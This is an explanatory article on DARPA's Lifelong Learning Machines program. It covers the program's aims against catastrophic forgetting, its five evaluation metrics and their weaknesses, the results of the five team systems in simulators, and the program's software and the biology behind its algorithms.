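# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program: results and legacy

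## What DARPA asked for and how it measured success

Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which is part of the Pentagon and funds high-risk technology. DARPA announced the program in 2017, and the main contracts ended in 2022. It funded universities, companies and national laboratories to build AI systems that keep learning after deployment without losing what they already know. DARPA called this lifelong learning, though most researchers now call it continual learning. A lifelong learner takes on a sequence of tasks, keeps its earlier skills, and uses them to learn later tasks better or faster.

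### Why deployed networks stop learning

A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and deploy the network.

They have a practical reason for the freeze. A network's skills share the same weights, and ordinary training on new data adjusts those weights to suit only that data, without protecting the settings that old skills depend on. A drone's vision system trained for long enough on fire trucks, with no cars in the mix, may stop recognizing cars. Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1989 paper on the problem by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen.

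The usual workaround is to take the system offline and retrain it on a dataset that includes the new material. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) calls this process "long and arduous". Praveen Pilly of HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, presented this cycle for self-driving vehicles at a program workshop, DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021). The vehicle logs what happened just before a surprise and sends the log to the cloud. Engineers retrain the base model, recheck all its core capabilities, and send out a software update several weeks later. Pilly called this process "unacceptable".

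On its program page, *L2M*, DARPA argues that military situations are unpredictable, that forces have to adapt quickly, and that a system limited to its training becomes a safety hazard in conditions it wasn't trained for. At the 2021 workshop, Aswin Raghavan of the research institute SRI International said that a platform that depends on stealth cannot easily collect data and send it to a cloud server, so it would have to learn on board. He added that adversaries will change their behavior to evade whatever the model has learned. He also contrasted the 8,000-hour life of an F-16 airframe with that of a fielded machine-learning model, which he marked as unpredictable. These arguments are plausible, but they come from the funding agency and from a contractor who used the same talk to look for military partners.

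### The program and its two phases

DARPA announced L2M in March 2017, in *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience*, as a four-year program under Hava Siegelmann, a program manager with a long-standing interest in how living things learn. Siegelmann said of taking systems out of service to retrain them, "This approach is just not scalable." DARPA wanted systems that would learn while operating, apply what they learned to situations they had not been programmed for, and stay within limits they could not override.

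The program had two technical areas. The first covered complete learning systems and their components, along with tools for monitoring a system, limiting how far it could adapt, and intervening when necessary. The second covered the biological mechanisms by which animals learn and whether engineers could turn them into algorithms.

In May 2018, DARPA presented teams with a wide range of approaches in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). A group at the University of California, Irvine planned to study how the hippocampus and the cortex divide the work of memory. Tufts University looked at regeneration in animals such as salamanders, hoping to build robots that could alter their own structure. The University of Wyoming started from memory reconsolidation, the process by which a brain reworks a memory after recalling it. Hod Lipson's group at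 Columbia University had already trained a neural network to reproduce itself, which is difficult because the network changes as it learns, so what it must reproduce changes too.

In Phase 1, contractors showed their progress through demonstrations. *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), the final report from the contractor Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, describes a typical one. A simulated drone that could recognize sedans and vans only from ground level learned to recognize them from the air. It then returned to the first intersection to show that it could still recognize the sedans, and afterward learned fire trucks as a new category. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) reports that HRL spent the same phase on nine separate components, each aimed at a different part of the problem.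 Such work can show that a mechanism has an effect, but it provides no way to compare a drone that recognizes trucks with a program that plays a strategy game.

Phase 2 focused on measurement. The researchers regrouped into five System Groups, each of which built a complete learning system in its own simulated environment. The simulations covered household robots, drones, road vehicles, open-world exploration and the game StarCraft II. The groups went through evaluations at fixed points, starting 9 months into the phase and including months 12, 15 and 18 (M12, M15 and M18). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) calculated the official scores from logs that the teams submitted. By October 2021, Ted Senator had taken over as program manager.

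Aguilar-Simon and colleagues call APL the program's independent evaluator. That is a fair description of its role in calculating the metrics, but New and colleagues, who worked at APL, say that working groups of contractors, evaluators and DARPA's advisers developed the definitions and metrics together. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023), the main published account of the evaluations, has authors from APL and all five groups.

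### Three conditions and two kinds of test

Baker and colleagues hold that a system must meet three conditions to count as a lifelong learner:

- **Continuous learning.** It learns from a changing stream of tasks, some new and some recurring, and copes with noise and irrelevant information.
- **Transfer and adaptation.** Experience makes it better, on average, at the next task it meets, whether or not it has met that task before.
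- **Scalability.** It can go on learning for an arbitrarily long life with limited memory and time.

A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a network that never changes won't forget what it knows, but it can't learn anything new.

To test the conditions, the evaluators gave each system an artificial "lifetime" of learning blocks, each training it on one task, and evaluation blocks, each testing it on all the tasks with learning switched off. Tasks came in variants different enough that the system had to learn each one. In a driving simulator, for example, one task might be driving from one point to another, with light traffic, heavy traffic and night-time as variants.

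The two main arrangements of blocks were the condensed and dispersed scenarios. In the condensed scenario, each task variant gets a single learning block, long enough for the system to master it. This tests whether the system retains a skill after a long time without training on it. The dispersed scenario splits the same amount of experience into three shorter blocks spread over the system's lifetime, with the variants in a new random order each round, to test how the system copes with frequent switching. Teledyne's later evaluations used three tasks with two variants each, which makes six learning blocks in the condensed scenario and eighteen in the dispersed one.

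A single lifetime is weak evidence because this kind of training is noisy and task order affects the results. Teledyne submitted only three runs at month 9, but completed 33 condensed and 34 dispersed runs at month 15.

### The five metrics

Each simulator produces its own raw scores, such as classification accuracy, enemy units defeated or total reward. The metrics compare a system's score on a task with its score on the same task at another time, or with the score of a single-task expert, a system trained only on that task. Because they never compare scores from different tasks, the same five metrics could apply to drones and to StarCraft.

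| Metric | Condition | Formula | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Continuous learning | Average of (test score on a task after learning other tasks − test score just after the task's own latest learning block) | 0 |
| Forward transfer, A to B | Transfer and adaptation | Test score on B after learning A ÷ test score on B before learning A, with B not yet learned | 1 |
| Backward transfer, B to A | Transfer and adaptation | Test score on A after learning B ÷ test score on A just before learning B, with A already learned | 1 |
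| Relative performance | Scalability | Sum of the system's scores while learning a task ÷ sum of the expert's scores over the same number of experiences | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | Scalability | (System's peak ÷ expert's peak) × (expert's experiences to peak ÷ system's experiences to peak) | 1 |

"Peak" here means the highest value of a rolling average, so that one lucky episode does not set the peak. An "experience" is the smallest useful unit of practice, such as one complete drive. For each metric, the evaluators average over tasks, or over pairs of tasks, to get one number per lifetime. They count forward transfer only once for each pair, since a task is new only once.

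The following example uses invented numbers. A system learns task A and then task B, and is tested on both at each stage.

| Invented test scores | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 10 | 10 |
| After learning A | 80 | 20 |
| After learning B | 72 | 78 |

Learning A doubled the score on B from 10 to 20 before the system had practiced B, so forward transfer is 20/10 = 2. Learning B then lowered the score on A from 80 to 72, so backward transfer is 72/80 = 0.9 and performance maintenance is 72 − 80 = −8.

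The other two metrics compare the lifelong learner with a single-task expert. Suppose an expert on B peaks at 80 after 150 experiences, while the lifelong learner peaks at 78 after 100. The lifelong learner's sample efficiency on B is (78/80) × (150/100), or about 1.46, because it reaches a slightly lower peak much sooner. Relative performance compares the total scores during learning. If the lifelong learner totals 6,000 over its 100 experiences and the expert totals 5,000 over its first 100, the result is 6,000/5,000 = 1.2.

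This imaginary system passes on three metrics and fails on two, and both failures come from the same eight-point drop. With only two tasks, performance maintenance and backward transfer are close to duplicates. In a longer sequence they differ, and performance maintenance shows slow erosion more clearly. If the system then learns a task C and A slips from 72 to 70, backward transfer from C to A is 70/72, or about 0.97, which looks like almost no loss. Performance maintenance still compares A with its original 80, so it averages the 10-point loss with the earlier 8-point loss, giving −9 for task A.

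### What the scores can hide

If task B started at 1 instead of 10 in this example, with everything else unchanged, forward transfer would rise from 2 to 20/1 = 20. The metric would be ten times as large, even though the system would reach the same score on B and its gain would less than double, from 10 points to 19.

The evaluators ran into this problem. Baker and colleagues had wrongly assumed that scores at or near zero would be rare. They added an alternative formula, the contrast, which divides the difference between two scores by their sum. In the example, the contrast rises from (20 − 10)/(20 + 10) = 0.33 to (20 − 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.90, much more gently than the ratio, and with positive scores it can never exceed 1. But a contrast is harder to interpret, so they reported ratios anyway. New and colleagues also recommend rescaling raw scores to run from 1 to 101, because a minimum of zero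 can make the transfer metrics uninformatively large. Rescaling prevents division by zero but not the jump in the example, where B starts at 1. Some teams reported forward transfer above 10, but whether that represents a tenfold benefit depends on the starting scores.

The choice of raw score matters too. Teledyne switched from accuracy to precision between M12 and M15. Its version of accuracy gave partial credit when the drone answered "unknown", while precision counted only confident answers. Under accuracy, the M12 system had a performance maintenance of about +2, after a correction. When Aguilar-Simon and colleagues reran that system on one of the M12 scenarios with precision as the score, they got −32.

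A system that learns nothing and scores the same on every test gets 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for both kinds of transfer, which puts it exactly at the threshold on three of the five metrics. Only comparison with an expert shows that it has learned nothing. Baker and colleagues found relative performance to be their most robust measure. The expert need not be the best possible specialist, though. Teledyne used its own architecture with equivalent settings, trained on one task. In that case, a relative performance above 1 means that the other tasks helped the system, but it doesn't show that the system beat the state of the art.

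The program's own data support reading all five together, because the metrics correlated only weakly or moderately with one another across the evaluations. The strongest correlation, between forward transfer and relative performance, was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sample efficiency and performance maintenance had a slight negative correlation (−0.25), which may mean that faster learners forget more.

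The five metrics leave out two of DARPA's original requests. One, part of the 2017 goal, was that a system stay within limits it cannot override. The other was the limit on memory and time in the scalability condition, whose two metrics instead measure performance and learning speed relative to an expert. A system could score well on both while its memory use grew without limit. Baker and colleagues list computational cost among the things that still need to be measured consistently.

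### Thresholds and targets

The thresholds in the table are used to determine whether a system showed each aspect of lifelong learning. DARPA also set separate, more demanding program targets. A system with a sample efficiency of 1.1 would pass the threshold but could still miss DARPA's target.

Aguilar-Simon and colleagues mark scores above the threshold in green and those above the target in a darker green, but they do not give the target values. At M18, a sample efficiency of 2.74 beat the target and one of 1.45 did not, so the target was between the two. Their relative performance of 1.03 also fell short of its target, whereas Pilly reports that HRL beat "key program targets" with an improvement of about 25 percent over single-task experts. If both teams had the same relative performance target, it was between 1.03 and roughly 1.25. These ranges are rough inferences, and DARPA may have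 set different targets for different evaluations.

### The metric that the program dropped

The early evaluations had a sixth metric, performance recovery. When a system returns to a task after a change or an interruption, its score often drops and then climbs back. Recovery time is the number of experiences it needs to regain its earlier level. A good lifelong learner should recover faster each time. The metric is the slope of a line fitted to successive recovery times, with its sign reversed so that a positive value means recovery is speeding up.

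The idea is sensible, but noise can easily distort the score. In one of the early scenarios, each task appeared three times, which left only two recovery times per task to fit a line to. In another invented example, a system needs 50 experiences to recover the first time and 40 the second, for a score of +10. If noise raises the second figure to 60, the score becomes −10, and an improving system appears to be getting worse. Both recovery times are estimated from jumpy learning curves, so both add noise to the score.

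Teledyne scored −31.88 at M12, with a standard deviation of 61.81. Other teams' results were also erratic, and the program stopped reporting the metric after that evaluation. Baker and colleagues concluded that designers should be wary of any measure built on changes in another noisy measure, and they hoped to reformulate this one later.

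## What the teams achieved by the close in 2022

### Early demonstrations

In 2019 DARPA publicized a robotic limb from the University of Southern California, in which motors pulled on tendons much as muscles do in an animal's leg. Its controller learned a walking motion by itself after about five minutes of random movement, and it could recover when something disturbed its balance. Francisco Valero-Cuevas, also at the university, was scheduled to speak at DARPA's October 2021 workshop about a robot that learns to move while operating. Slides from HRL Laboratories (2019) list other early results, including self-play that starts learning before a system has any explicit task or labels.

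These projects showed fast learning from little experience, but Teledyne's simulated drone tested more directly whether a system keeps old skills. Before learning about fire trucks, it correctly classified 99.9 percent of ground views of sedans and vans, 88.9 percent of aerial views of sedans and 97.5 percent of aerial views of vans. After a few training examples, it recognized 42 percent of aerial views of fire trucks, up from zero, and its accuracy on sedans and vans did not change.

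In the live demonstration, the drone labeled unfamiliar views of vehicles itself. It flew down until it could confidently recognize a sedan, then tracked the car while climbing and attached the label "sedan" to the new views from above. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report, however, that the simulator supplied the object tracker, and that they excluded from the accuracy figures any vehicle that a separate detector had missed. The drone also stored two fire trucks as unrelated objects until a human operator grouped them.

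In a second demonstration, the drone learned from a proximity alarm to avoid street umbrellas and traffic lights at some altitudes and ignore them at others. In a supporting experiment, the system had to choose whether to count, avoid or ignore each object. It chose correctly 82.7 percent of the time as it learned, but it ignored 10 percent of the objects it should have avoided.

### Five systems in five simulators

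In Phase 2, each System Group built its tests around three tasks. The table gives one main result per group. The figures after ± are standard deviations of scores across simulated lifetimes.

| Metric | Threshold | UPenn, object search, M18 | Teledyne, condensed, M18 | HRL, condensed | Argonne, L2Explorer, M18 | SRI, condensed, M18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | 0 | 4.4 ± 11.3 | 0.56 ± 0.98 | −0.24 ± 5.73 | −4 ± 11 | −3.05 ± 1.76 |
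| Forward transfer | 1 | 3.11 ± 2.36 | 11.69 ± 0.47 | 10.02 ± 4.92 | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 1.42 ± 0.11 |
| Backward transfer | 1 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.19 ± 0.26 | 2.3 ± 1.6 | 1.0 ± 0.03 |
| Relative performance | 1 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 2.49 ± 1.31 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 1.17 ± 0.11 |
| Sample efficiency | 1 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 2.74 ± 1.70 | 10.02 ± 13.88 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 16.18 ± 5.19 |

The table can't be used to rank the teams, because each team faced different tasks and compared its system with its own experts. Baker and colleagues, who published these scores, say the goal was never to find the best system.

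### UPenn: household robots

The University of Pennsylvania's group used AI Habitat, a simulator, with 3D scans of real homes. A robot had to use images from its camera to find an object such as a chair or a sink. It learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward score.

At M12, the group added intrinsic motivation (extra rewards that the system generates for itself), expecting it to help the system reuse knowledge and learn faster. Instead, the system forgot badly, with a performance maintenance of −60.1, and its sample efficiency was only 0.66.

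The group then switched to the LPG-FTW algorithm, which divides what it learns between a store shared by all tasks and a small set of values for each task. Performance maintenance increased to −14.0 at M15. After more tuning for that metric, it reached 4.4 at M18, while forward transfer rose from 0.89 at M12 to 3.11.

Relative performance improved much less, from 0.75 to 0.88. The final robot kept its skills on average, but it was still worse at each search than a robot trained only for that search. LPG-FTW had done better in earlier published tests, and the group suspects that realistic homes made the tasks harder.

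UPenn also compared two ways of classifying household objects. A network that shares parts between tasks had a sample efficiency of 1.61 and a performance maintenance of −0.44. Meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly, had a sample efficiency of 3.40 but a performance maintenance of −20.81. The group chose to develop the slower, more stable network.

### Teledyne: drones

Teledyne's drone classified emergency vehicles and traffic equipment in the AirSim flight simulator. A pretrained detector found the objects, and an algorithm called Uncertainty-Modulated Learning compared each one with stored templates. If a template fit well, the algorithm adjusted it slightly. If not, it tried others. When none was close enough, it created a new template, so unfamiliar objects did not overwrite what the drone had already learned.

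Teledyne's approach was inspired by neuromodulation, chemical signaling that changes how readily brain circuits respond and learn. Its drawback is that new templates take up memory. Teledyne also added a component, loosely modeled on sleep, that reorganized stored knowledge between learning blocks.

At M18, the system met all five thresholds in the condensed scenario and beat DARPA's targets for forward transfer and sample efficiency. It narrowly cleared or only matched the other three thresholds. In the dispersed scenario, it fell just short on performance maintenance (−0.18) and relative performance (0.96), and beat only the forward transfer target.

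Teledyne also ran an ablation, testing its system with and without the sleep-like component. Forward transfer was higher with the component (11.69 versus 10.47), but performance maintenance was lower (0.56 versus 1.68).

### HRL: cars and motorcycles

In the driving simulator CARLA, HRL's STELLAR system learned to drive a car, a motorcycle, and a motorcycle in the opposite lane. The motorcycle handled differently from the car, and its camera pointed 45 degrees to the side. The system earned reward for moving toward its destination and gaining speed in the assigned lane, and any collision ended the drive.

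STELLAR combined 11 components. One, Sliced Cramer Preservation, estimates which weights matter most to old tasks and resists changes to those weights. Another generates imitation experience from earlier tasks for the network to rehearse. The system met four of the five thresholds in both scenarios, missing only performance maintenance (−0.24 in the condensed scenario, −2.21 in the dispersed).

HRL suspected that the protection was too strong for the dispersed scenario. Its learning blocks are short, so the system may lock in a half-learned skill that then gets in the way. To test this, the team cut the protection setting to 10 percent of its normal value and compared 15 matched pairs of lifetimes:

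| Dispersed scenario | Normal protection | 10 percent protection |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −2.73 | 0.26 |
| Forward transfer | 9.96 | 9.52 |
| Backward transfer | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Relative performance | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| Sample efficiency | 7.07 | 3.23 |

Weaker protection improved retention, as HRL had predicted, but roughly halved sample efficiency. The changes in relative performance and sample efficiency were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the gain in performance maintenance was just short of significant (p = 0.055).

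Pilly reports a 25 percent gain over single-task experts, much smaller than the gain of about 149 percent that the 2.49 in the main table would mean. HRL's final report also lists 7.5 times the learning efficiency and a 3.5-fold improvement in forward transfer. The report covers a month 21 evaluation and driving in different weather, so its figures and the table's may come from different tests.

### Argonne: open-world exploration

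Argonne National Laboratory's group took its ideas from the brains of insects and other small animals. Its system controlled when and where in the network learning took place and limited how far each update could spread. For reinforcement learning, it stored experience in short-term and long-term memories that together never held more than one task's worth.

The group tested the same learning method in L2Explorer, a 3D world where the system had to identify targets, get past distractions and gather objects, and in Roundworld, a simpler version that Argonne built. The method met every threshold in Roundworld, with a performance maintenance of 15 and a relative performance of 5. In the more complex L2Explorer, it scored −4 and 1.2 on the same measures, and both scores varied so much between lifetimes that neither was clearly different from its threshold.

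### SRI: StarCraft II

SRI International's group worked on small battles and resource gathering in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its system alternated between playing and a "sleep" phase, when it trained on examples that imitated its earlier experience. The M18 version replayed the network's internal representations of that experience. Between M12 and M18, relative performance in the condensed scenario rose from 0.91 to 1.17 and forward transfer from 1.15 to 1.42, but performance maintenance rose only slightly, from −3.70 to −3.05.

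An ablation at M15 suggested that the timing of sleep mattered. When SRI's system slept on a preset schedule, it scored −5.68 on performance maintenance, worse than the −3.41 of an ordinary learner without SRI's replay method. When a statistical detector triggered sleep after detecting a change in the game, the score rose to −0.53.

This improvement is about 5 points, and the reported standard errors for the two scores are 2.13 and 4.49. The result is therefore promising but uncertain, though Baker and colleagues call it significant. The detector also improved performance maintenance from −5.40 to −1.93 in a scenario that alternated between two tasks, again with large standard errors.

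### How many thresholds did the systems meet?

Baker and colleagues tested 18 configurations of the five systems on five metrics each, checking whether each average was reliably above its threshold. In the text, they report that 52 of 90 results met or exceeded the threshold, but in the caption to their table of test results, they report 45 of 85. The discrepancy appears in both the preprint and the journal version.

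The table also has a problem with its p-values. A small p-value here should mean that an average so far above the threshold would be unlikely if the true value were at the threshold. But UPenn's meta-learning classifier has a p-value below one in a million for a performance maintenance of −20.81, far below the threshold.

An appendix lists t-values, whose signs show the direction of each difference. The t-value for this result is −8.20, so the p-value appears to be for the wrong direction. Eleven of UPenn's 25 results have both a small p-value and a negative t-value.

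Counting only results with a p-value below 0.05 and a positive t-value gives 49 of 90:

| Metric | Configurations reliably above the threshold, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | 3 |
| Forward transfer | 13 |
| Backward transfer | 9 |
| Relative performance | 10 |
| Sample efficiency | 14 |

The counts for performance maintenance and forward transfer match those in Baker and colleagues' text, so the error in their total probably lies elsewhere. Removing one configuration that passed four tests gives the caption's 45 of 85, so the caption may describe an earlier, shorter table.

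Teledyne's two rows also seem to be swapped, because the t-values labeled as the ablated system's fit the full system's averages better. If so, the total is unchanged, but the full system's backward transfer of 1.00 was not reliably above the threshold.

The corrected total still includes older versions and ablations, so it isn't a success rate for the finished systems. Of the 25 main results in the first table, 20 have averages that reach their thresholds, and 16 pass the statistical test, or 15 if Teledyne's rows are swapped.

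The t-values for performance maintenance show that 3 of the 18 configurations reliably improved on old tasks, 4 had no clear change, and 11 reliably got worse. A score that isn't reliably above 0 doesn't necessarily mean that a system forgot, because one that remembered everything perfectly but never improved on old tasks would score exactly 0.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their standard was "perfection" and that it can penalize a system too heavily. This is a fair defense of HRL's −0.24, which is indistinguishable from perfect retention, and of UPenn's stable classifier, whose loss of 0.44 points was statistically reliable but tiny. It is less convincing for SRI, whose six configurations lost about 3 to 9 points on average. Forgetting was still common, although the figure of 3 out of 18 makes it look worse than it was.

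### Did better memory come at a cost?

Baker and colleagues see signs of a trade-off between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (adapting to new ones). Teledyne's sleep-like component fits this idea, since it improved forward transfer but reduced retention. Across all the evaluations, however, performance maintenance and forward transfer had almost no correlation (0.06). HRL's experiment doesn't fit a simple trade-off either, because weakening the protection of old skills improved retention.

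The evidence for a trade-off between retention and learning speed is somewhat better. UPenn's faster classifier forgot far more than its slower one, and HRL's system retained more but became much less sample-efficient. Baker and colleagues also cite UPenn's search robot, whose sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83 between M15 and M18 as its retention improved. This example is weaker because the M15 figure had a standard deviation of 1.96.

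### How far the results can be trusted

The large forward transfer scores need the most caution. Forward transfer is a ratio that a low starting score can inflate, and it also depends on the choice of tasks. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues ran Teledyne's M15 system on both the M12 and M15 tests, using precision as the raw score. Forward transfer was 1.46 on one of the M12 scenarios and 10.51 on the M15 tests. The M15 tests included each task in both morning and dusk light, and learning one version probably helped the drone with the other.

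SRI's tasks also made transfer easier, because four of the six variants involved combat with similar rewards. The group expected even an ordinary learner to show high forward transfer.

Teledyne's apparent progress depends partly on its change of raw score from accuracy to precision. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report that the system went from meeting one threshold at M12 to all five at M18, which is true if precision is the raw score throughout. But Teledyne used accuracy at M12, and by that measure the system had already met four of the five thresholds after a correction.

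Teledyne switched from accuracy to precision because accuracy scores had bunched near the top of the scale, which made the program's metrics less informative. The change was reasonable, but precision ignores "unknown" answers, so a drone that often answers "unknown" can score well while failing to identify many objects.

Baker and colleagues used early versions of the systems to roughly estimate computing time, which the official scores left out. They found that the lifelong learner took 1.27 to 2.53 times as long as a single-task expert to process one learning experience. They describe this measure as crude, partly because it mixes the time spent running the simulator with the time spent learning.

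All five Phase 2 systems ran in simulation, and some tests simplified the problem further. Teledyne's drone worked from stored images, and the team assumed the drone already had the labels it needed. In Phase 1, finding those labels had been part of the demonstration.

Some tests also used few lifetimes. Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 per test, but the published averages and t-values imply that UPenn's result of −60.1 at M12 came from only four. The lifetimes were also short for systems meant to keep learning indefinitely. Even the dispersed scenario had only 18 learning blocks.

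## Papers, software and influence on later research

L2M funded papers and software as well as the five systems. HRL's team alone published 14 conference papers in Phase 1, according to HRL's *STELLAR Program Aims for Autonomous Vehicles With Permanent Memories*. The program's influence on later research is harder to establish. Many groups were already working on catastrophic forgetting when it began, so similar ideas or vocabulary in a later paper are weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be outside researchers running the program's software, adopting its metrics or building on its algorithms.

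### Software and test environments

APL released the program's scoring system as two Python packages. The first, l2logger, can be used alone or with the second (Nguyen, 2022). Researchers connect it to a learning system to record a result at least once per experience. The second package, l2metrics, reads those logs, compares them with logs from single-task experts and calculates the scores.

The manual *Lifelong Learning Metrics (L2Metrics)*, from lifelong-learning-systems, lists eight measures: the program's five, simple averages of training and test performance, and performance recovery, which the program had stopped reporting. Users can also add their own. The manual's sample output includes scores of 12.63 for forward transfer, 1.08 for backward transfer, and 0.91 for sample efficiency. Very large forward transfer scores like this one made the teams' results hard to interpret.

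The l2logger and l2metrics packages show little sign of maintenance since the program ended. The latest l2logger release on the package index piwheels is dated April 19, 2022, and the l2metrics copyright notice ends in 2022. No group outside the program appears to have published results using either package.

APL also built L2Explorer, the 3D world that Argonne's group used. Researchers describe a world in a text file that sets the map size, the lighting, and each object's position, color and reward value. The software builds a new world from such a file at every reset. Changing one entry, such as the color of the targets, creates a new task variant.

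In *L2Explorer* (2022), Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues wanted to let experimenters control how much two tasks differ, which is difficult in randomly generated worlds. They acknowledge that two tasks that look alike to a person may not help an algorithm transfer its skills, and that tasks that are similar for one algorithm may not be for another. This makes forward transfer scores hard to compare even when experimenters choose the tasks carefully. Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Machines* page still lists L2Explorer, along with MetaArcade, a tool for building 2D arcade games with controlled variations.

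Teledyne's final report lists two modules in the programming language Julia, UncertaintyPropagation.jl and ObjectDetector.jl. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues rate them at 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means they work in a laboratory.

The Missouri University of Science and Technology, a partner in Teledyne's group, produced a more polished Julia package, AdaptiveResonance.jl, with L2M as one of several funders. It implements algorithms based on adaptive resonance theory, Stephen Grossberg's account of how brains form stable categories. Teledyne's drone used an algorithm related to one of these to identify its current task.

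The software index Ecosyste.ms lists 28 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) for *AdaptiveResonance.jl* (2022) and no other packages that depend on it. One developer, Sasha Petrenko, made 489 of the package's 505 recorded changes. Work continued after L2M, and a later Ecosyste.ms entry lists the latest change as September 2024.

Another package, ProgLearn, came from the NeuroData laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which offered it to the program as a transition opportunity in a talk, *Lifelong Learning*. Ecosyste.ms' *proglearn* lists 36 stars and a last change in March 2025. Avalanche, a continual-learning library from outside the program, had 1,939 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Avalanche*. Stars are a crude measure, since a scientist can use a package without bookmarking it, but a gap of more than fifty to one suggests that most researchers looked to Avalanche for tools. Baker and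 colleagues suggested that their evaluation method could work well alongside Avalanche.

The clearest reuse of an L2M algorithm is at Teledyne, which was developing a camera system to sort recyclable material on a conveyor belt. Its original classifier was about 90 percent accurate with a few kinds of object but did much worse with 27. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report that Uncertainty-Modulated Learning, the method used in the drone, reached about 88 percent with all 27 and let users add more kinds on demand. Teledyne also added the algorithm to Astrocyte, its commercial vision software. Both uses go beyond the program's tests, though Teledyne was transferring its own work and supplied the performance figures.

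### The biology behind the algorithms

The program's most ambitious joint paper is a review, *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines* (Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, 2022). Its 43 authors include Siegelmann, the first program manager. Her successor, Ted Senator, suggested the review.

The review names six abilities that a lifelong learner needs. Four roughly match the program's conditions: transferring knowledge, avoiding catastrophic forgetting, exploiting similarities between tasks and using resources sparingly. The other two are tolerating noise and working without being told which task is the current one. None of the five metrics measures either of these separately.

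The authors then describe nine biological mechanisms that may supply these abilities, and the attempts to copy them:

| Mechanism | In living things | Example of an engineered counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Neurogenesis | New neurons form, even in adults | Networks that add units for new material |
| Episodic replay | Activity from waking hours recurs during sleep or rest | Retraining on stored or imitation examples of old tasks |
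| Metaplasticity | A synapse's history affects how easily it changes | Weights that resist change when old skills depend on them |
| Neuromodulation | Chemical signals linked to surprise, reward or uncertainty adjust learning | An uncertainty score that turns learning up or down |
| Context-dependent gating | Different groups of neurons respond in different situations | Networks that use only some of their units in each context |
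| Hierarchical distributed systems | Local circuits handle details of movement that the brain need not plan | Robots that combine reusable basic movements |
| Cognition outside the brain | Cells other than neurons process information electrically | A simulated network of such cells, trained as a logic gate |
| Reconfigurable organisms | Tissue goes on working after rearrangement | Clusters of living cells that move and repair themselves |
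| Multisensory integration | Animals combine several senses | A network that links sounds with images |

The first three have well-developed machine versions, each with a drawback. A network that keeps adding units will eventually grow too large, so it needs a way to detect whether new material is really new. Protecting important weights uses no extra memory, but the network's capacity is fixed and will run out if the sequence of tasks is long enough. Many such methods also need a signal when the task changes, which a machine in the field won't get.

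The simplest form of replay is to store all past data and constantly retrain on it. The review cites a more efficient approach from 2020 by Gido van de Ven, Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias, who showed that replaying a small sample can be enough, and that a network can replay its own abstract representations of past experience instead of the original images. SRI's final StarCraft system also replayed internal representations.

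The reconfigurable organisms are the furthest from conventional machine learning. Researchers at Tufts University, the University of Vermont and elsewhere let frog cells assemble into tiny moving bodies, now widely known as xenobots. Xenobots repair themselves after an injury and start moving again, and groups of them sweep loose particles into piles. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope that studying them will reveal new learning mechanisms for future algorithms, but the organisms are not evidence that a machine can learn a series of tasks.

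The review surveys the field, so some of its examples did not come from L2M. One of its examples of metaplasticity, a method by Kirkpatrick and colleagues for protecting important weights, appeared in 2017, the year DARPA announced the program. A method's biological label can also be added later. According to the review, other researchers had arrived at rehearsal, growing networks and weight protection without any clear biological inspiration.

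The main recommendation is to combine several mechanisms in one system instead of perfecting one at a time. The System Groups were already doing this with mixed success, as HRL's experiment with weaker protection showed.

### Two methods in detail

*Uncertainty-based Modulation for Lifelong Learning* (Brna, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm that Teledyne developed into the drone's learning system. The algorithm draws on adaptive resonance theory and on the apparent role of acetylcholine, a brain chemical, in signaling uncertainty. It measures its own uncertainty to determine whether to keep, adjust or add to its stored templates, and it can create a new template from a single example.

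The same signal can change what a circuit computes without changing its weights. At one level of the chemical, a group of simulated neurons adds up its inputs, and at another, it passes on only the strongest one. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues also added the algorithm to other learning systems, including a network that reads handwritten digits and a program that plays the video game Pong. In both, it helped performance recover after conditions changed. The algorithm can run 2,000 times per second on an ordinary processor, so it needs little enough computing power for small devices.

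SRI's researchers worked on how to make separately developed components work together. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework they built around two copies of a learner.

The "wake" copy practices the current StarCraft task by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its chance of taking advice from the "sleep" copy, which holds the skills from earlier tasks, starts above 80 percent and falls below 20 percent by the middle of practice. This gives the "wake" copy a head start if the old skills are useful and lets it stop relying on them if they are not.

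During sleep, the second copy learns to imitate what the first has just done. It also trains on simulated older experience, which it labels with the actions it would already have chosen. This teaches it the new skill while it practices the old ones.

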